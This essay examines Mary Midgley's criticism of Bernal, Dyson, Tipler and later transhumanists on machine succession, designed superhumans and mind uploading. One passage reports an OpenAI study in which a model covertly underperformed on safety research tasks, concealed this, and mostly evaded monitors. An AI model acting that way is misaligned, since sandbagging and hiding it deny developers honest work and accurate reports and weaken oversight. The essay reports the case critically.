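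Barrow and Tipler accept that *Homo sapiens* must become extinct, because the universe will end in extreme heat or cold. They argue that intelligent machines count as people if they behave like people, and that such machines may be "our ultimate heirs" and carry human values forward. This is machine succession, the idea that artificial beings will or should replace humanity as the leading form of intelligent life.

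In a collapsing universe, gravity can supply unlimited energy. The machines could therefore think faster and faster, fitting infinite thought into the finite time left, whereas Dyson's creatures think more and more slowly forever. At the final instant, the Omega Point, life controls all matter and forces in every logically possible universe and has stored all knowable information. A footnote adds that a theologian might call life at that point omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient.

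Midgley answers with Aristotle's remark that storage is for use, and says that storage "cannot be the aim of anything, let alone everything". The objection works if Barrow and Tipler meant the stored information to be the goal of the universe. Their sentence "And this is the end" can be read that way, though it may only mean that the process stops there. They could reply that the store belongs to a civilization that uses it. But at the Omega Point no time is left to use anything, so her question about the final state remains.

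She also thinks the information is a pretext and that the real motive is to escape death. She says the writers explicitly hold that life has no meaning now unless "our species" will go on for ever. This is wrong about Barrow and Tipler, who say plainly that the species is doomed and pin their hopes on its civilization and values. She is closer to the truth about where they find significance. They write that present life would have cosmic significance "because of what future life may someday accomplish". That makes its importance in the universe, if not all its meaning, depend on events billions of years away.

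### Dyson, Tipler and Midgley's criticism

Neither physicist seems to have answered Midgley directly. But Dyson had already written in a physics journal in 1979 that anyone asking how intelligent life might guide the universe has to consider its values and purposes. He raised these questions knowingly, so he cannot fairly be accused of smuggling them in. He and Midgley had a chance to discuss the matter in 2000, at a London symposium on science fiction and theology for the seventieth anniversary of *Last and First Men*. The Templeton Foundation (2000) listed both as participants.

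In 1994, two years after Midgley's article, Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* went further in the direction she had criticized, arguing that computers near the Omega Point would bring the dead back to life. Her suspicion about the motive fits this book much better than the earlier one. Tipler insisted, though, that he had begun as a convinced atheist and that "the inexorable logic" of his branch of physics had forced him to conclude that the central claims of Jewish and Christian theology are true. If so, he did not start from a wish for immortality. But his argument requires the universe to collapse, and the evidence that its expansion is accelerating suggests that it will not.

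### From living brains to programs

Midgley thinks two beliefs hold this world-picture together: that future progress is inevitable, and that people are really the same as computer programs. She calls both groundless superstitions. To counter both, she recommends the view of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas that soul and body are continuous.

Barrow and Tipler come closest to holding both beliefs. Counterbalance's *The Strong Anthropic Principle* quotes their Final Anthropic Principle, the claim that intelligent information-processing must arise and that "once it comes into existence, it will never die out". Dyson claims less, because his conclusion depends on a scaling law and an open universe.

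Neither belief is clearly Bernal's. He assumed progress to see where it would lead and allowed that it might stop. He also wrote before anyone had built a programmable electronic computer. His surgeons keep the living brain and replace its cells only gradually, and he never proposes to read out a mind and run a copy elsewhere.

Bernal supplies a premise that the later writers need. If a person can lose every original cell and keep "all the spirit", then the particular matter was never essential. Someone who accepts this has less reason to object when Dyson proposes moving life into colder matter, or when Barrow and Tipler propose transferring it to machines. One could still accept Bernal's replacement and reject theirs, on the ground that a person survives gradual repair but not copying. The later writers therefore extended Bernal's idea.

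### Bernal's own sources

Bernal also borrowed from earlier writers. He names Haldane and George Bernard Shaw, and credits Haldane with the artificial womb in which Bernal's future humans begin life. Haldane had predicted it in *Daedalus* (1923). In "The Last Judgment" (1927), Haldane imagined colonists on Venus whose radio sense keeps them in constant touch with the voice of their community, a step towards Bernal's compound mind. In Shaw's play *Back to Methuselah* (1921), very old people long to shed their bodies and become pure thought, much as Bernal's humanity may finally turn into light. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had also written about settlements in space before Bernal did.

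Bernal connected these ideas in sequence, so that the colony needs the new body and the new body makes the joint mind possible. Ćirković names both Bernal and Haldane as inspirations for Dyson and others, and a note on the science-and-religion website Counterbalance treats Dyson's and Tipler's proposals as recent variations in a century-long series. Bernal is a direct source for Dyson's lecture and for Stapledon's artificial planets. In the tradition as a whole, he is better described as someone who passed on earlier ideas, and Midgley's line would be more accurate if it began with several people.

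### Moravec, Kurzweil and the singularity

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Its best-known forecasters include the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both expected machines to match and then far exceed human intelligence, and people to keep up by merging with machines. Kurzweil calls the moment of transformation the singularity.

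Midgley continued her criticism in 1995, when she and the geophysicist Ivan Tolstoy reviewed Marshall Savage's *The Millennial Project*, a plan for colonizing the Galaxy in eight steps. In her part of the review, published in Times Higher Education as *Cosmic escapism*, she quotes Savage's hope that people will reach out to each other "like neurons in the developing brain" and form a network of harmonious minds. This closely resembles Bernal's compound mind, but the review does not mention Bernal, though it does mention Dyson and Tipler. Midgley objects that Savage's scheme needs beings as docile as social insects, who could save the earth by cooperating and so would not need to leave it.

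Midgley's last book, *What Is Philosophy for?* (2018), has a part called "Singularities and the Cosmos", which opens with the chapters "What Kind of Singularity?" and "Can Intelligence be Measured?" She therefore took on the later prophecy of the singularity herself, though nothing in the titles shows that she traced it to Bernal.

DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, groups Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler under "techno-theology", meaning that they expect from technology the salvation that believers expect from God. In his account, all three treat a person as a set of patterns that a machine could decode and embody again. This is the same idea as Midgley's second superstition.

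Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, trace the movement mainly to Moravec and to Kurzweil's popular books. They find earlier roots in the work of the engineer Vannevar Bush and the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and I.J. Good, who wrote between the 1940s and the 1960s. Geraci finds the same pattern in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a perfect new world replaces a corrupt present one. This history does not include Bernal. He may be linked to Kurzweil through Dyson or science fiction, but so far the only evidence is the resemblance between their ideas.

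Kurzweil's recent work resembles Bernal's most closely. In a passage quoted in Human Life Review, he describes people expanding their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". Like Bernal, he keeps the living brain and has engineers add to it, whereas Moravec describes minds moving into machines.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Critics have recently revived the charge that plans for space are a religion in disguise. The subtitle of Mary-Jane Rubenstein's *Astrotopia* (2022) is *The Dangerous Religion of the Corporate Space Race*, and Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks Silicon Valley's hopes for artificial intelligence and space empires. In *We the Living* (2026), Ćirković defends space settlement against both. He opens with a passage by Wells about humanity leaving its slum, and he mentions neither Bernal nor Midgley, although he had called Bernal's book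 a great inspiration to prophets and futurologists in an earlier guide.

Ćirković objects to critics who keep asking which part of humanity space settlement would save. He thinks the question is absurd, because humans are one species and a catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy every culture. Nobody asked which part of humanity would benefit from eradicating smallpox. He adds that people gain from great projects they take no part in, as he gains from the Bolshoi Ballet though he cannot dance.

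This is a good answer to critics who treat humanity as if it were already several species. It does not work for the future Bernal described, in which settlers become a different kind of being and may keep the others under observation. Ćirković can defend settlement by appealing to a single human "we" only if he leaves out this dimorphism, whereas Dyson allowed for humanity dividing into a million species.

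## Whether people can design their superiors, and whether they should want to

Midgley's arguments against building superhumans would matter even if Bernal had influenced nobody. She doubts both that people can design beings better than themselves and that such beings would be worth having.

### The lesser and the greater

Midgley writes that "the idea of the lesser designing the greater seems incoherent", and asks whether a child could invent an adult, a fool a genius, or a crook an honest person. She argues that people put their own faults into what they make, and that these faults grow more glaring as the work gets more ambitious. People today would know what faults to expect in a superman built by an earlier century, and she sees no reason to think the present century would do better.

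Her examples mix a claim about ability with a claim about character, and the claim about ability has turned out to be false. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, although none of its designers could have done so. They were able to build a system that could find the winning moves without knowing those moves themselves.

Midgley's claim about character and aims is still open. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model had, and OpenAI thought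 an open refusal would often have been right. But OpenAI had not intended the concealment, its monitors mostly missed it, and it did not find the exact cause. This one case does not prove Midgley's claim, and it isn't quite what she predicted, since there is no evidence that the model got this fault from its makers.

Bernal partly avoids Midgley's objection, because nobody in his scheme designs a finished superior being. People alter themselves a step at a time, and altered people soon control the medical profession that carries out the next step. Each mechanized man also has spare nerve connections, so he can add a new sense or limb when he needs one. Bernal expects people's aims to change along the way, because getting what they want changes them, and they then want something new. He doubts, for example, that an educated Athenian would have thought modern civilization a worthy result of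 his efforts.

Midgley and Bernal agree that ideals change from one age to another. She concludes that the present age has no special right to build its ideals into a new species, whereas Bernal thinks we have no special right to judge the new species by ours. His gradual method lets later people correct earlier mistakes, but only if they still recognize them as mistakes. Midgley (2003), in *The Myths We Live By*, raises this difficulty about the Extropians, a transhumanist group whose manifesto proposed to "reshape our motivational patterns and emotional responses". She asks how they know that they will still want to continue the project afterwards. They might also fail to notice that a change had made them worse, because they would be judging it with the altered motives.

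### Which parts of the forecast now have tests behind them

People who hope for superhumans often answer doubters that the public once thought no train could go faster than twenty miles an hour. Midgley replies that the railway engineers tested their work as they went. She doesn't think a project deserves trust just because it is scientific, since bad science is as common as bad logic or bad history. In her later book she adds that talk of "engineering" living things encourages false confidence. An engineer can move a cog from one machine to another because people designed both machines and understand them, but nobody designed plants and animals. She objects less to any single project than to the speed and scale of the whole enterprise, and she accepts that society can absorb changes introduced "slowly, tentatively, and critically".

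By this standard, Bernal's forecasts about space have done fairly well. Rockets work, and in 2010 the Japanese probe IKAROS used a sail to get thrust from sunlight, much as he had imagined. People have lived on the International Space Station since 2000, though unlike the inhabitants of his globes, they depend on supplies from the earth.

Surgeons can also connect nerves to electrical apparatus, as Bernal predicted. Cochlear implants, which send sound to the auditory nerve as electrical pulses, have been in routine use for decades. In 2006 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported that a paralysed man with electrodes in his motor cortex could move a computer cursor, and open and close an artificial hand, by intending to do so. Trust in such devices is the limited kind of faith that Midgley approves of, since doctors try each one on a few patients and can see whether it helps.

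There is much less evidence for the compound mind. In 2014 Rajesh Rao's group at the University of Washington described sending one volunteer's brain signals over the internet to a magnetic coil above another volunteer's head, which made the second volunteer's hand move. Sending a simple command this way is very little evidence that brains can share memories and feelings, as they would in Bernal's compound mind.

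No one has kept a human brain alive and thinking in a case, either. In 2019 a Yale team led by Nenad Sestan pumped a blood substitute through pigs' brains four hours after slaughter. This restored some activity in the cells, but the team saw none of the coordinated electrical activity that goes with awareness.

Some transhumanists would instead preserve the brain's structure, in the hope that someone will later emulate it by running a working copy on a computer. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that its connections were still visible under an electron microscope. The method uses a chemical fixative that kills the tissue, so it helps the patient only if emulation works. In 2024 an international team published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring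 map leaves out much of the chemistry that affects how neurons behave. Preservation has some tested engineering behind it, but anyone who relies on it to survive death still needs what Midgley calls blind faith.

Midgley's test can help us judge how much confidence a forecast deserves now, but not what is possible. In 2003 she compared the excitement over genetic engineering with the early excitement over atomic power and artificial intelligence, and wrote that hard experience had forced people to scale back many of the early claims about artificial intelligence. That was reasonable at the time, but machines have since done much of what the early enthusiasts promised, even though the enthusiasts may have had poor grounds for their faith.

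### Intelligence among other ideals

Midgley quotes the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who said that the main thing stopping people from making supermen was ignorance of their biochemistry. She thinks an earlier difficulty is that nobody has said what a superman would be like. He might be a super-Einstein, a super-Buddha, a super-Napoleon, or a mixture of all three designed by a committee. She also asks where the superwomen come in.

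Midgley says enthusiasts avoid this choice by assuming that people need only more of the intelligence that tests measure, and that this intelligence has its own genes. She calls it cleverness. It is useful, but clever people can be just as weak and wicked as stupid ones. Intelligence in the usual sense also includes imagination, good sense and decent aims, and she sees no prospect of isolating those in a gene.

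One could answer that cleverness helps with almost any other ideal. People who want to end famine or prevent war have to work out how, so it may seem sensible to increase intelligence first and argue about its uses later. Midgley would rightly say that this makes cleverness an expedient, not an ideal, and that in bad hands it adds to the danger. But she overstates her case when she says that nobody could start on such a scheme until people had settled their conflicts of ideals. Schools already try to make children cleverer, and parents with very different ideals still send their children to them. She also argues that superhumans would arrive too late to help with present troubles, because people take twenty years to grow up. This applies to breeding, but not to machines or to Bernal's surgery on adults.

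Bernal wanted future people to have more than high test scores. He expected them to put a large part of their sexual energy into art. As they replaced natural surroundings with artificial ones, they would have to decide what form the universe ought to take, and he called this decision "nothing more nor less than art". He thought feeling would remain, but in a subordinate place. People would control their feelings and call up whatever mood suited the job they were doing.

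Bernal thought that most people of his own time, given such control, would choose to stay ecstatically happy. The man of the future, however, "will probably have discovered that happiness is not an end of life". Bernal offers no argument for this, and by writing "discovered" he assumes that it is true. Plenty of people would agree that a life of induced bliss lacks something, but even if happiness is not the purpose of life, it doesn't follow that research and experiment are. Bernal calls experimentation "the essential quality of life", while Midgley's examples of real ideals are lasting peace and human brotherhood. She points out that people can start practising those now, without waiting for a new species.

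### What everyone else would get

The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who also hoped for a higher humanity, worried about what this goal would mean for people who were not scientists. He decided they were more than "manure in the soil" for an elite culture, and wrote that the forgotten majority would not have lived in vain, provided they too had tried to climb. Midgley respects him for raising the problem, but asks who could complacently write that as the epitaph for nearly the whole human race. She says Day and the molecular biologist Francis Crick do not consider such people at all. Scientists would have the satisfaction of designing superhumans in their own improved image, but "what anyone else could get from the transaction never emerges".

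Bernal says the people left behind would have peace, plenty, the arts and their religions. This is much more than Dobzhansky offers them, and they would not have to take part in any ascent. Bernal could reasonably say that many political programmes promise less.

His claim that the arrangement should please both sides is harder to accept. The inhabitants of his human zoo do not know that they live in one, so they may be pleased with their lives but cannot be pleased with the arrangement. And if happiness is not an end of life, as Bernal believes, he is giving most of humanity something he thinks second-best and keeping the better thing for the scientists. He could answer that some people would prefer the simpler life, but that is a fair defence only if they know about the alternative and are free to choose it. Talented people, at least, would have that choice while science still recruited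 from the whole population, but nobody living on earth would have it after a permanent split.

Bernal does better on who takes the risks. Gregory Stock, in *Redesigning Humans* (2002), writes of people "offering ourselves as vessels" for a transformation whose outcome they cannot know. Midgley remarks that the people being offered would really be their unfortunate descendants, since Stock has in mind parents choosing their children's genes. Bernal's patients are adults who have already had a full natural life, and the first of them would otherwise die.

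### Whether a mind can leave its body

Bernal treats the distaste for such changes as a force that might stop the mechanizers, while Midgley thinks it may contain a reason that people have not yet put into words. In the sixteenth century, when most people took judicial torture for granted, Montaigne and a few others expressed disgust at it, and their feeling gradually led other people to think again. Midgley admits that disgust can also come from chance associations, or from physical revulsion such as a horror of cats, so people have to find out where it comes from. The distaste for the mechanized man probably comes from a belief that the body is part of the person and not just equipment.

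Midgley defends this belief in two chapters of *The Myths We Live By*, which she based on an earlier essay, "The Soul's Successors". She begins with the history of the opposite view. Enlightenment thinkers, she says, replaced the soul with the free individual, whom they pictured as a will guided by an intellect and housed by chance in a body. The picture helped free voters from kings and churches, but it also suited men who left the care of bodily life to others. Rousseau demanded freedom in the education of boys but wanted girls to get used to restraint, and Thomas Carlyle, who preached heroism, said that his wife had been a "soft cushion" between him and the world. Midgley thinks that Bernal and Dyson carry the same picture to its extreme, and she jokingly compares their future to a divorce in which Reason finally leaves the body, the wife he has complained about since the eighteenth century.

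This history may explain why the picture appealed to people, but it doesn't show that the picture is false. Midgley's main argument is that thinking and choosing cannot be separated from feeling and imagination. People who claim to live by intellect alone also follow feelings, without noticing which ones. She finds "no set of perforations down the middle of a human being" to show where mind and body should be separated. In *Against humanism*, she says that "body" and "mind" are names for two aspects of one person, which need different methods of study, as shape and size do. She criticizes materialists who rejected the idea of spirit but kept the idea of inert matter that went with it, and then had trouble explaining how such matter could be conscious.

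Midgley accuses Bernal of an "extraordinary, paranoid revulsion from the human body". Bernal does show contempt for it, saying that the limbs blackmail a civilized worker into taking exercise. But he also gives every human being at least sixty years to enjoy it, and he does not propose a mind without a body. He says only "a Brahmin philosopher" would want to live as an isolated brain. He would connect the nerves for touch, temperature and muscle position to the new machinery, and those that monitor the internal organs to the apparatus that supplies the blood. He suspects that smell may be too closely tied to the brain for surgeons to move it outside the case that holds the brain. Midgley's objection therefore applies less to the mechanized man than to Dyson's and Tipler's later schemes, or to Bernal's own final stage, in which humanity turns into light.

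Bernal also admits much of what Midgley says about mind and body. He writes that the connections between them "must exceed our imagination". He does not know whether his new beings would be emotional or rational. He cannot tell whether the coldness of modern intellectuals is a sign of development or of dangerous repression, and adds that knowing would hardly help, because the new beings would have a different physiology.

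Transhumanists reply that function matters, not flesh. Kurzweil, whom Midgley quotes by way of Stock, expects "the essence of our thinking" to move gradually into better machinery. Bernal relied on the same idea when he imagined replacing brain cells with synthetic ones. If a device replaced one neuron and responded to every signal exactly as the neuron did, the other neurons would carry on as before, so the person should think, feel and act as before. If one replacement makes no difference, it is hard to say which later one would end the person's life.

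Midgley's account of the person does not refute this argument. If thought depends on feeling, engineers would also have to reproduce feeling and whatever the rest of the body contributes to it. That would make the task much harder but not impossible. Her comparison with shape and size may even help her opponents, because a sculptor can reproduce a clay figure's shape and size in bronze.

But the argument covers only replacements that change nothing, and transhumanists want to change a great deal. The Extropians intend to alter their emotional responses. Bernal's mechanized man never eats or walks on his own legs, so hunger and tiredness could not play the same part in his life, however good the surgery. Someone could accept that a person would survive an exact replacement and still doubt that the same person would survive the improvements. Bernal himself wrote that the psychology of the completely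 mechanized organism "must remain a mystery".
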